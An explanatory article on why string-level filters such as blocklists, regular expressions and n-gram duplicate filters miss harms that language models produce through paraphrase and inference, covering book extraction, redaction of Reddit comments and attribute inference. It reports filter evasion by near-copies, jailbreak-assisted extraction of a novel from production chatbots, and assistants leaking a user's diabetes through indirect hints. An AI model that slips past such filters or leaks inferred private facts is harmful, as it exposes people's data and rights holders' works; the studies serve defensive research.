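# String-level filters and the harms that language models produce through inference

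## String-level filters and harms that arise by inference

A string-level filter is a rule that allows or blocks a text based only on the characters it contains. It checks for a listed word, a pattern of characters, an exact copy of a protected passage, or a close resemblance to a listed sequence. Companies that run language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, apply these rules to what users type and to what the models answer. Engineers also apply them earlier, to remove names and phone numbers from documents or to keep unwanted pages out of a model's training text.

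A string-level filter works when the string itself is harmful, as with a leaked credit card number. Often, though, the harm comes from information that no forbidden string states but that someone can work out from what is there. This is harm through inference. For example, a reader may be able to work out someone's home city from a text that never names it, and blocking a list of city names would not prevent that. Researchers have measured harm through inference in copied training text, redacted personal data, pseudonymous accounts, DNA orders, training-data filters and the monitoring of live models.

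### How the filters decide

The simplest string-level filter is a blocklist. Software compares the text with a list of words or phrases and acts on any match. *Create your guardrail*, a manual page from Amazon Web Services, describes an exact-match filter of this kind, to which customers can add profanity or the names of their competitors.

A regular expression describes a pattern of characters instead of a particular word. NVIDIA's guardrail documentation gives one for US social security numbers, which matches three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits. The same documentation has a pattern for "password" that matches only the whole word, so it misses "passwords" and "mypassword". Many official numbers also carry a check digit, which the issuer computes from the other digits, so software can repeat the calculation and reject a random run of numerals. Microsoft's *PII entities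 supported by Presidio* (PII stands for personally identifiable information) says that Presidio, the company's open-source tool for finding personal data, does this for payment cards and international bank account numbers.

Engineers use n-gram matching to filter copied text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The filter stores the n-grams of the protected text and blocks any output that contains one. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) explain in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that a small n blocks common phrases that belong to nobody, while a large n lets real copies through. Copilot, the programming assistant from the code-hosting company GitHub, uses a related check. It compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in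 total, with an index of public code. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so the newest code may be missing.

Named-entity recognition uses a statistical model to tag phrases as people, places or organizations. The model is trained on text in which people have marked the names, and it uses neighboring words to classify each phrase. Microsoft's *Recognizers Development* recommends such models for Presidio because lists and regular expressions miss many personal details. Amazon's detector for personal data also relies on context. According to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, "Jane Doe Street" counts as an address rather than a person's name, a distinction that a list of names alone could not make, while a city mentioned by itself does not count as an address. Named-entity recognition identifies what kind of thing a phrase names, but it does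 not detect what the sentence reveals about someone.

A semantic filter judges what a text means or does. It may be a classifier trained on labeled examples or a language model given an instruction. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) defines the second kind formally. Given a collection of documents and a condition q in plain language, such as "the opinion reverses a lower-court ruling", the model returns 1 or 0 for each document, and the filter keeps the documents with a 1. No word list could do this reliably, because a judge can phrase a reversal in many ways and can use the word "reverse" while upholding a ruling. Running a large model on every document takes a lot of computation, so many systems run a small model first. They accept its answer when its score falls below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and send only the documents that score in between to the large model.

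Near-identical messages show the difference between the two approaches. In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) tested a commercial semantic filter for fraud, bullying and similar harms on synthetic messages, some of them in pairs. The harmless message in each pair kept the opening, the sender and most of the words of the harmful one, but dropped the request for money or codes. The service judged both messages correctly in 139 of 149 pairs. But it flagged only 63.6% of third-party reports of harm in progress, compared with 95.1% of messages written by perpetrators. Tuzhykov had sent the third-party reports without the setting that the service offers for them.

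### Restatement, context and assembly

Harm gets past a string filter in three ways. One is restatement, which puts the same content into different characters. A pattern that matches digits will miss a phone number written out in words. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, add that synonyms and pronouns have the same effect, and that "she's getting a divorce" is as private as the version with the woman's name in it. An n-gram filter can also miss a close paraphrase, because a few changed words can break up every sequence long enough to match. None of this requires bad intent, since people have many ways of saying the same thing.

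Readers draw on what they already know to make inferences from context. If a redaction tool, which is software that removes or rewrites the identifying parts of a text, cuts the word "Paris" from a message, a reader can still infer the city when the writer complains about the crowds under the Eiffel Tower outside her window. Brown and colleagues give a subtler example in which Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob asks about custody of the children. Deleting Alice's message leaves Bob's question, from which a reader can still infer the divorce. It is also hard to decide how much else to delete, such as a later remark that Alice is "single", because removing everything related to the secret may leave no usable text, while removing too little leaves the secret in place. In 2022 Brown and colleagues thought that existing methods could not recognize such connections. Language models have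 since become much better at it, so a semantic filter now has some chance of catching both examples.

Assembly combines pieces of information that are harmless separately. In May, a family posts a photo of the front of their house, with the number visible. In June, they post from a beach and say they are all away until the 20th. A burglar who reads both posts knows which house is empty and for how long. The missing piece here is another text, rather than general knowledge as in the Paris example. A filter that checks one post at a time will find nothing wrong with either, however accurately it interprets each one.

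### How much text a filter sees

Whether a filter works on strings or on meaning is a separate question from how much text it receives before each decision, though the two are easily confused. The amount can range from a phrase to the traffic of many accounts, and each increase makes it possible to detect something that could not be detected with less text.

| What the filter receives | What comes within reach |
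|---|---|
| A phrase | A card number |
| A message | A landmark that gives away a deleted city name |
| An exchange: a request with its answer | The answer "yes, in March", once the filter has the question whether Alice is getting divorced |
| A session: one whole conversation | A custody question that comes twenty messages after Alice's name |
| One account | The house number in May and the beach in June |
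| Many accounts | The same two posts, one from each parent |

How much text a filter sees is a separate question from how well it interprets that text. A blocklist run over ten years of one account's posts still establishes only which words occur in them. An excellent language model that receives the posts one at a time will miss that together they reveal an empty house. Some gaps in coverage are simpler. Amazon's detector for personal data does not check the arguments that a model passes to outside tools. Email addresses are among the easiest things to detect, but if the model passes a customer's address to a program that writes a file, the address goes through unmasked, as AWS warns.

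OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes assessing risk across an account's conversations instead of within a single one. A model writes short factual notes about earlier conversations that bear on a serious risk. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them when a later request would look innocent by itself. In OpenAI's internal tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, the updates improved safe responses by 52% in cases of danger to other people and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

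More text does not always help, however. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes using a language model to tell real leaked passwords and keys from strings that merely resemble them. Whole files and repositories added noise, cost and delay, so the engineers gave the model a few selected facts about how the program used the suspect value, such as whether it went into a login request. This removed 75.76% of a set of customer-confirmed false alarms.

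### Recall, precision and false alarms

A filter's recall is the share of harmful items that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Because harm is rare, a filter can have a very low false-positive rate and still have very poor precision.

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter flags 99 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which makes about 1,000. Whoever reads the alerts meets about ten false alarms for each true one, and precision is 9%. In general, with p for the share of requests that are harmful, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate,

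$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

Better recall barely helps here. Raising recall to 100% would add one true alarm to the 99. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would reduce the false alarms to about 100, about as many as the true ones.

People tend to leave out p when they estimate such figures, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works out the consequences for software that detects computer intrusions. Axelsson assumed a small site with a million log records a day, of which 20 came from real intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate as low as one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. He expected that if there were many more false alarms than that, the person on duty would learn to ignore every alarm.

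A rate of one in 10,000 is realistic for some harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and the company accepts some false positives to get useful recall. Published test results can overstate a filter's precision in real traffic, because test sets often contain about as many harmful items as harmless ones. The commercial filter had a precision of 98.2% on Tuzhykov's English messages about money mules (people who pass stolen money through their own accounts), but his cautious lower bound on its precision was 12.8% for traffic in which 1% of messages are harmful.

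### Why string-level filters remain in use

A string-level filter can keep false alarms very low for secrets with a fixed form, and the issuer can make that form easier to detect. GitHub redesigned its access tokens, the long passwords that programs use to log in, partly so that scanners could find leaked ones. The old tokens were strings of 40 hexadecimal characters, which looked just like many harmless codes. The new ones start with a distinctive prefix and end with a six-character checksum. GitHub expected the prefix alone to reduce its scanner's false-positive rate to 0.5%, and the checksum to remove nearly all the remaining false positives. Even Brown and colleagues, who doubt that any automatic removal can guarantee privacy, accept its use for details that are well defined and do not depend on context.

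Comparing a text with a list also takes very little computing, whereas monitors that read text with a second model can add significant delay and expense, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Microsoft considers anything above 100 milliseconds per 100 tokens probably too slow for Presidio's detectors.

A fixed rule also gives the same result for the same text every time. When Tuzhykov ran his 2,332 cases through the commercial service three times, 74 (3.2%) received a different decision in at least one run. Anyone can also inspect a rule. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 478 patterns for particular companies' keys and tokens, so a programmer can look up whether the scanner covers a given type. A trained classifier has no such list, and the only way to learn what it flags is to test it.

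In practice, companies use string-level filters and machine-learning models together. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists blocklists and hash-matching, which compares digital fingerprints of content with those of known material, alongside classifiers and reasoning models. Human reviewers then examine flagged items along with the surrounding conversation. GitHub uses regular expressions to find leaked keys and a language model to find ordinary passwords. Passwords vary so much in structure that regular expressions often overwhelmed security teams with false alarms, according to GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI*.

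## A filter that blocked every verbatim copy of training text

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, which researchers call memorization. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute how likely each possible next token is. For some passages, mostly ones that occur many times in the training text, the weights give the original continuation nearly all the probability. Memorization is verbatim if the model reproduces the passage exactly and approximate if it produces a near-copy. To test for either, researchers usually give the model 50 tokens from a training document and compare the next 50 tokens it produces with the original.

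In 2022 almost all of this research counted only exact copies. GitHub had built Copilot's duplicate filter on a similar idea, though the filter ignored differences in spacing, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). Ippolito and colleagues wanted to know what such a filter would miss even if it caught every exact copy. They built their own stricter filter, MemFree, because GitHub had not published Copilot's training data or the details of its filter. They tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on a public dataset, the Pile.

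### How MemFree works

The simplest way to filter copied text is to wait until the model has finished, compare the output with the training text and discard it if it matches. Ippolito and colleagues saw two problems with this. A model that strongly favors a memorized passage may produce it again on every new attempt, so the user gets nothing. And an output that copies a few lines and then wanders off does not match as a whole, so the copied lines get through. MemFree therefore checks each token before it enters the text:

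1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token and proposes one.
2. The software joins that token to the n − 1 tokens before it and looks up the resulting n-gram in a list made from the training text.
3. If the n-gram is on the list, the software sets the token's probability to zero, and the model chooses another, which goes through the same check.
4. If the n-gram is not on the list, the token enters the text and the model moves on to the next one.

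Suppose that the training text contains the sentence "the old ferry leaves the harbor at noon and returns before dark", that each word is one token, and that n is 4. The list then holds nine four-word runs, from "the old ferry leaves" to "and returns before dark". A user types "the old ferry", and the model's first choice for the next word is "leaves". That would complete a listed run, so the software uses the model's second choice, "departs". The next three words, "the harbor at", pass because every four-word run ending in one of them now includes "departs". Then "noon" would complete "the harbor at noon", so "midday" replaces it, and "nightfall" later replaces "dark" for the same reason. The output is "the old ferry departs the harbor at midday and returns before nightfall". It shares no four-word run with the original but still tells the reader when the ferry leaves and returns.

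Looking up every token in 800 GB of text would be far too slow, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact way to record which items belong to a set. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an n-gram, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns it into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, the software computes its positions again. If any of those bits is 0, nobody ever added the n-gram. If all of them are 1, somebody probably did, though other n-grams may have set the same bits by coincidence. The filter thus never misses an n-gram that it holds, but it sometimes reports one that it does not hold. For a false-positive rate f, the space it needs is

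$$\text{bits per n-gram} = \frac{-\ln f}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

At the false-positive rate of about 1% that Ippolito and colleagues accepted, the filter needs 9.6 bits per n-gram, however long the n-gram is. They set n to 10 and, because models mostly memorize repeated text, stored only the 10-grams that occurred at least ten times in the Pile. The filter took up 1.6 GB, enough for roughly 1.3 billion n-grams. Storing every 10-gram would have taken 40.5 GB. One processor core could do 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds.

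The filter worked as designed. The largest GPT-Neo model, with 6 billion weights, continued more than 12,000 of the test passages exactly without the filter and four with it. Those four were too rare to be on the stored list.

### The near-copies that got through

Many outputs were still recognizable copies. When the filter blocked the exact next token, the model often produced a misspelling, a different punctuation mark, an extra space or a synonym such as "&" for "and", then continued the memorized passage, even though nobody had asked it to disguise the text. As in the ferry example, after one changed token the filter cannot block the next n − 1 tokens. Most 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes to pass. MemFree made outputs less similar to the originals on average for models of every size, but averaging obscured the cases in which a reader would have recognized a copy.

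To count near-copies, Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU, a score first designed for grading machine translation. It starts with the share of words in the output that also occur in the original, p₁, and the same share for runs of two, three and four words. For two texts of equal length, the score is

$$\text{BLEU} = (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Identical texts score 1. A filter with n = 10 would require a 50-word output to differ from the original in at least five words. If only the 1st, 11th, 21st, 31st and 41st words differ, the four shares are 45/50, 40/49, 35/48 and 30/47, and the score is 0.76. Ippolito and colleagues counted anything above 0.75 as a near-copy. When they applied this rule to models running without MemFree, they found up to twice as many memorized passages as with exact matching.

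The researchers warned that the threshold can both undercount and overcount memorized text. It misses the ferry sentence, which has a BLEU score of zero because it shares no run of four words with the original, even though it clearly derives from it. It can also overcount, because many of the near-copies that survived MemFree were lists of numbers, and a model can continue a regular list correctly without having memorized it. Undercounting may have been the larger error, since every example above 0.75 that the researchers read looked clearly memorized, and so did some below it. They still advised against simply using the score as a filter, because it could block a good deal of legitimate text.

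Copilot's filter had the same weakness, in that the model could still produce public code with small changes that the filter did not match.

### How long a match has to be

Ippolito and colleagues called their choice of ten tokens very conservative, and it blocked text that nobody needs to protect. A model running MemFree could not write "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" or the full name of the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974. In a standard dataset of US bills, 88.6% of the human-written summaries contained at least one 10-gram that the filter would have blocked. The Bloom filter's false matches explain part of this. At a false-match rate of 1%, a text of 200 tokens has about an 85% chance of containing at least one. The problem was worse in other languages. GPT-Neo splits Russian words into many small tokens, so ten tokens cover only a few words, and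 in one Russian test set the filter matched 43% of all 10-grams. Leaving sources that anyone may copy, such as Wikipedia, out of the filter would reduce these errors. A larger n would too, but it would also let the model copy longer passages.

Proving memorization requires much longer matches than filtering does, because short ones can occur by chance. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. He was objecting to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), which counted a word of a book as reproduced if it lay in a matching run as short as five words. By that measure, the ordinary version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reproduced an average of 7.4% of each of 81 copyrighted books. But its longest copied run was 26 words, so none of its output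 would count as copying under the 37-word minimum.

Liu and colleagues' best-known figure is that models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books after further training. Cooper considers it invalid because a five-word match can be a coincidence or can come from the plot summary the researchers gave the model. Liu and colleagues' own breakdown partly supports him, since 77% to 90% of the matched words, depending on the experiment, were in runs of five to nine words. But the longest run exceeded 460 words, which neither chance nor a summary could explain, and Cooper accepts the long runs as genuine reproduction.

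### Books in newer models

Later studies count near-copies from the start. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) used models whose weights anyone can download, so they could compute the probability of a copy instead of waiting for one to appear. They treated a 50-token output as a near-copy if at most five token insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn it into the original. They called a sequence extractable if the exact text and its near-copies together had a probability of at least 0.1%.

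An early Llama model from Meta had a 14% chance of reproducing one sequence from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, and at least a 72% chance of producing either the exact text or a near-copy. Over the whole novel, the larger Llama 2 70B had 4,324 extractable sequences, and exact matching would have missed 1,606 of them, or 37%. A typical difference was a space after a dash. Exact matching missed more sequences in larger models, and only 76 in the smallest Llama 2. On Wikipedia articles, counting near-copies raised the extractable share for another open model, OLMo 2 32B, from 1.42% to 2.57%. The share stayed near zero for articles written after that model's training, so chance resemblance does not explain the result.

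Some models have memorized whole books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that a single opening passage was enough to start a model reconstructing a heavily memorized book. Researchers obtained nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B this way. Lemley and Cooper (2026) compare samples with the book in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, and most of the differences are in formatting or in American versus British spelling.

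Commercial chatbots add further protection, since companies train them to refuse such requests and may filter their outputs. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these systems in August and September 2025. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, which their software assembled by joining exact matches separated by only a few words. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, both without a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards. With a jailbreak, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% and then refused to continue. They recovered 10% or less of most of the other books. The settings differed between systems, so the figures can't be used to rank the models, and newer models may behave differently.

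Even this measure does not count paraphrases. GPT-4.1 scored exactly 0% on *A Game of Thrones*, but in samples of its output, Ahmed and colleagues found scenes from the book retold in new words, with the same characters and events.

### What duplicate filters do now

In 2023, GitHub began letting Copilot users choose between blocking suggestions that match public code and seeing where the matching code comes from (GitHub, 2023). When a programmer accepts a matching suggestion, Copilot now records the addresses of the files that contain the code, along with the license if it finds one. The programmer can then credit the source or remove the code. A false alarm is therefore much less disruptive, because a match on a common snippet produces a notice instead of blocking the suggestion. Some Copilot products offer only these references and do not support blocking.

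GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. That figure counts only matches to code in the index, which excludes private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub. Copilot also does not check suggestions that the programmer has edited. Other companies can run the same check on their own models through Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety.

Google has a filter for prose as well as code. During the book experiments, Gemini sometimes returned an empty response with a link to documentation about the recitation of copyrighted material. Ahmed and colleagues still recovered three quarters of a novel from the model.

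### Near-copies in court

Copyright law has never required an exact copy. In the United States the test is substantial similarity, and a federal appeals court held in 1947 that infringement "is not confined to literal and exact repetition". Courts partly decide the question by asking how an ordinary reader or listener would respond to the two works, which no fixed value of n can settle. Lemley and Cooper conclude that the near-verbatim copies researchers have extracted are similar enough to infringe. (Lemley has in the past represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits that the article discusses.)

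American judges have begun to apply this test to chatbots. In 2025 a federal court in New York refused to dismiss claims that outputs of OpenAI's models were substantially similar to the plaintiffs' works. A California court had earlier rejected a much broader claim, that every output of a model infringes the books in its training data. The New York litigation continues, and in October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief opposing the defendants' request for judgment without a trial.

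A Munich court went further on November 11, 2025, when it largely sided with GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, in a suit against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. GEMA had argued that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics "almost verbatim", in the words of Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The court held that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics both by memorizing them in the model and by delivering them to users, as Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*. It dismissed a separate claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

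If the first part of that holding stands, no output filter can prevent the infringement, because the copy remains in the weights even if users never see it. In the same month, however, an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy. American courts have not yet decided the question. Lemley and Cooper expect them to find a copy inside a model only if the work is easy to extract. Under that test, a good output filter could help a company, but the filter would have to stop near-copies too.

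## Guessing personal facts from redacted Reddit comments

Language models can also reveal facts about people whose words were never in their training text. In attribute inference, a model uses clues in a few of a stranger's comments to work out facts such as the writer's age or home city, and it can often do so correctly. A filter that blocks memorized passages does not prevent this, because the model infers these facts from the comments it is given.

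Researchers have studied attribute inference much less than memorization. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, used GPT-4.1 to sort 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They found that 48.4% dealt with leaks of training data and only 5.8%, or about 77 papers, with indirect inference. Many of those 77 were about older problems, such as recovering a person's attributes from numerical representations of text.

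Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested whether nine language models could guess personal facts from real Reddit comments. In their example, a commuter complains about a nasty intersection and writes, "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". A hook turn is a right turn that drivers make from the left-hand lane, and it is particularly common in Melbourne. GPT-4 inferred "Melbourne" from the phrase, although the comment contains no place name. Other places have hook turns too, so GPT-4's answer was only a good guess.

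### The Reddit profiles

Staab and colleagues collected 520 random Reddit profiles with 5,814 public comments, written between 2012 and early 2016. They took comments only from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves, such as city forums. Two of the researchers read the profiles and labeled as many as they could of eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. For each label, they rated their certainty and the difficulty of finding the information, both from 1 to 5. This took 112 working hours and produced 1,184 labels, of which the study used the 1,066 with a certainty of at least 3.

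GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%), for which there were only 40 labels. An age guess counted as correct if it was within five years of the label. Larger models did better. The smallest version of Llama 2 scored 51%, and the largest scored 66%. The labelers had more information than the models, since they could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for the harder cases.

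The whole run with GPT-4 cost about $20 and took less than half an hour. At $20 an hour, the human labeling would have cost about $2,250, roughly a hundred times as much. People could always profile a stranger this way, but the labor made it impractical to profile thousands.

Memorization probably does not explain the results, even though the comments were public and years old. Staab and colleagues tested for it by giving most of the models the beginnings of 720 longer comments to continue. The few close matches were things like web addresses and well-known jokes.

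### What redaction left behind

The researchers then redacted the comments with Azure Language, a commercial Microsoft service that recognizes named entities, and gave GPT-4 the results. The service replaced places, addresses, people, organizations, events, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money with asterisks, as well as words such as "husband". It redacted anything with a confidence score above 0.4 out of 1, a setting that favors deleting too much over too little.

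GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to 55%. The test covered five attributes because the service did not support sex, education or relationship status. The percentages and label counts in the paper imply that GPT-4 got 410 of 507 labels right before redaction and 274 after, so redaction eliminated about a third of the correct answers.

The effect depended on how hard it had been for a person to find the fact. Staab and colleagues invented the example comments in this table, modeling them on real ones.

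| Hardness | Example of a clue | Labels | Correct before redaction | Correct after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The writer mentions being an entrepreneur | 187 | 85% | 44% | 41 |
| 2 | The writer was six at the 1969 moon landing | 174 | 78% | 59% | 19 |
| 3 | The writer was in first grade at the moon landing | 95 | 78% | 64% | 14 |
| 4 | The writer commutes to somewhere near Stanley Park (Vancouver) | 38 | 84% | 53% | 32 |
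| 5 | The writer grew up near ruins that are now partly in the British Museum (Athens) | 13 | 69% | 62% | 8 |

Redaction helped most when the writer had stated the fact outright, because there was a phrase to delete, and less when the reader had to combine clues. Level 4 breaks the pattern because those cases often depend on looking up a name, such as a local event's, and the service deletes names. The 8-point loss at level 5 is weak evidence because GPT-4 only went from nine correct labels out of 13 before redaction to eight after. The decline from level 1 to level 3 is much more reliable because it rests on 456 labels.

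Slang can be a clue to personal facts. One of the invented comments, written in Singapore slang, complains about seats on public transport. A redaction tool would delete its mention of Malaysia, but the comment also calls people "kaypoh" (nosy) and ends a sentence with "leh". Removing every such word would mean rewriting the comment in standard English.

More surprisingly, GPT-4 still got 44% of the level 1 facts right. The service may have missed some of the phrases that stated these facts, or the rest of the profile may have contained enough clues to infer them. The published figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

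Microsoft designed the service to find certain kinds of phrase, so leaving "hook turn" alone is hardly a defect. The experiment is therefore better evidence about named-entity recognition as a way to protect privacy than about redaction in general. But other tools also have trouble with implied facts. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a dozen tools and found that most hardly reduced the risk of identification when a text only implied the identifying details.

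### How far to trust the labels

The Reddit users never confirmed their ages or locations, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with the labelers. Staab and colleagues labeled about a quarter of the dataset a second time to check the labels' consistency. The two labelers agreed on 222 of 246 labels, and most of the disagreements were minor, such as "Boston" versus "Massachusetts". GPT-4 matched 92.7% of the labels on which both agreed, which suggests that some of its apparent mistakes were due to doubtful labels.

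But labelers can agree because they share a stereotype. The forums in the study included one for makeup and one for beards. If a labeler and GPT-4 both assumed that a comment about makeup came from a woman, the study counted the guess as correct, even if a man had written the comment. A second test partly addresses this concern. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 tweets by 1,900 people from a research competition that had supplied its own labels for sex, and it classified 90% of them correctly. The best specialized system in the competition had reached 82%, on a different sample. So GPT-4's success at guessing sex does not depend on the researchers' own labels, although any stereotypes it uses would still produce wrong guesses about people who don't fit them.

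The 85.5% also applies only to facts that a labeler had already found. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible facts, and the 1,066 labels cover about a quarter of them. The study did not measure how often a model would make a confident wrong guess about the rest. Someone who ran GPT-4 on arbitrary profiles and believed every answer would probably be wrong much more often than 14.5% of the time.

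### Newer models

Staab and colleagues did not release the Reddit profiles because they contained real personal data. Many later researchers have instead used SynthPAI, a public dataset of more than 7,800 comments that language models wrote while playing invented people, as *SPARC* (2026) describes. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured an accuracy of 70.6% for GPT-4o and 67.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SynthPAI. The two models scored 71.2% and 68.4% on the synthetic examples that Staab and colleagues had published. The original GPT-4 had scored 73.7% on those examples in 2023, with the small advantage of seeing the question that each comment answered. The newer models did no better, perhaps because some comments do not contain enough information to determine the answer.

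Asking people to rate inferences about themselves avoids the problem of uncertain labels. In a pilot study, *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (Seki and Tahara, 2026), 15 Japanese ChatGPT subscribers asked GPT-5.2 what it could infer about them from their conversations. They rated about 72% of the inferences 5 or 6 on a six-point scale of correctness. That share was lower for concrete facts such as current residence (67%) and family (45%), and higher for the overall profile (80%). The concrete facts are the better test, because people readily accept flattering or vague descriptions of themselves. With only 15 participants, all of these figures are rough.

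Models can also leave clues about their own users. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant that had access to notes about an invented user. Three of the notes pointed to a sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy or financial trouble. The assistant answered routine messages for the user, for example about a hotel booking. The researchers checked its replies against a list of words for the attribute, which is a string-level filter. They also asked another language model to guess the attribute from each reply.

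When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol never used a listed word. Yet in 25.2% of cases, after a correction for lucky guesses, the second model named the condition among its first three guesses for at least one of five replies. The figures were 16.2% for Sonnet-5.5 and 16.3% for Gemini-3.8-Flash, which also used listed words in fewer than 1% of cases. A typical revealing reply asked for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. Asking only whether the room had a refrigerator would have met the need without revealing the diabetes. Huang and colleagues counted only cases in which the assistant could complete the task without using the sensitive notes. The users were invented and the recipient was a language model, so the rates may be different for a real hotel clerk.

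### Photographs

A photograph may contain no text for a string-level filter to check. In April 2025, ChatGPT users began uploading pictures of dim bars and ordinary street corners and asking OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models where the pictures were taken. Mireshghallah and Li report that the models often answered correctly. People chose which examples to share, so the examples cannot establish an error rate.

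*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes more systematic studies. Tömekçe and colleagues found that generally more capable models inferred personal attributes from images more accurately. Luo and colleagues found that models trained to reason step by step were good at locating photographs and seldom declined to do so. Existing safety filters did not flag these requests as harmful, and adding warnings about location to the instructions could make the models worse at other tasks.

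### When models refuse

Companies can also train their models to refuse requests to profile someone, but in 2023 they had hardly begun to. Staab and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Meta's models refused none of their requests and Anthropic's refused 2.8%. Google's refused 10.7%, but many of those refusals involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safeguard. The researchers shared their findings with all four companies before publication.

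Some newer models are more likely to refuse these requests. Krčo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the attacker in their tests because the newer GPT-5 "often refuses to guess an individual's attributes". They did not report how often it refused. Yan and colleagues wrote in the same month that such requests do not trigger refusals, but the commercial models they tested were all older than GPT-5. In tests with images, *MultiPriv* (2025) reports moderate to high refusal rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5 on English privacy tasks and low rates for the open Qwen3-VL models.

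Refusals offer limited protection because people can switch to a model that complies. Anyone can download Llama 2, whose largest version matched two thirds of the labels in 2023. A model also has to distinguish a stalker from a user with a legitimate reason to ask, such as someone checking what their own posts reveal.

### What people notice in their own writing

If neither redaction nor refusals are reliable, people could try to leave the clues out of their own comments. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) surveyed 240 American adults to test how well people notice such clues. Each participant read four comments from SynthPAI and judged which of eight attributes a language model could infer from them. Each comment revealed one attribute, which participants spotted 48% of the time, compared with the 40% that the researchers expected from random answers. They were best at noticing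 clues to location (67%) and worst at noticing clues to occupation (21%).

The researchers then told the participants which attribute the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple instruction, succeeded in 50% of cases. Rescriber, a tool that removes explicit personal details, succeeded in 24% when it replaced them with placeholders and 12% when it used vaguer terms. Its figures cover only the comments in which it found something to change, and its designers did not intend it to prevent inference.

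In a sample of 124 rewrites, people mostly paraphrased, and paraphrasing was the least successful strategy. A comment about driving people around revealed that the writer was a taxi driver. One participant changed this to giving people rides, which kept the clue. ChatGPT removed the driving, and the inference failed. In a ghost story set in the Munich Residenz, a former royal palace, ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and a model could still infer Munich. A participant prevented this by writing instead about a local ghost story spot and an executed man.

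People may be better or worse at spotting personal clues in their own writing than in these comments. They know more about their own lives and have more reason to care, but they probably overlook clues that seem ordinary to them, as a hook turn might to someone in Melbourne. Outside a study, no one tells them which fact they are giving away.

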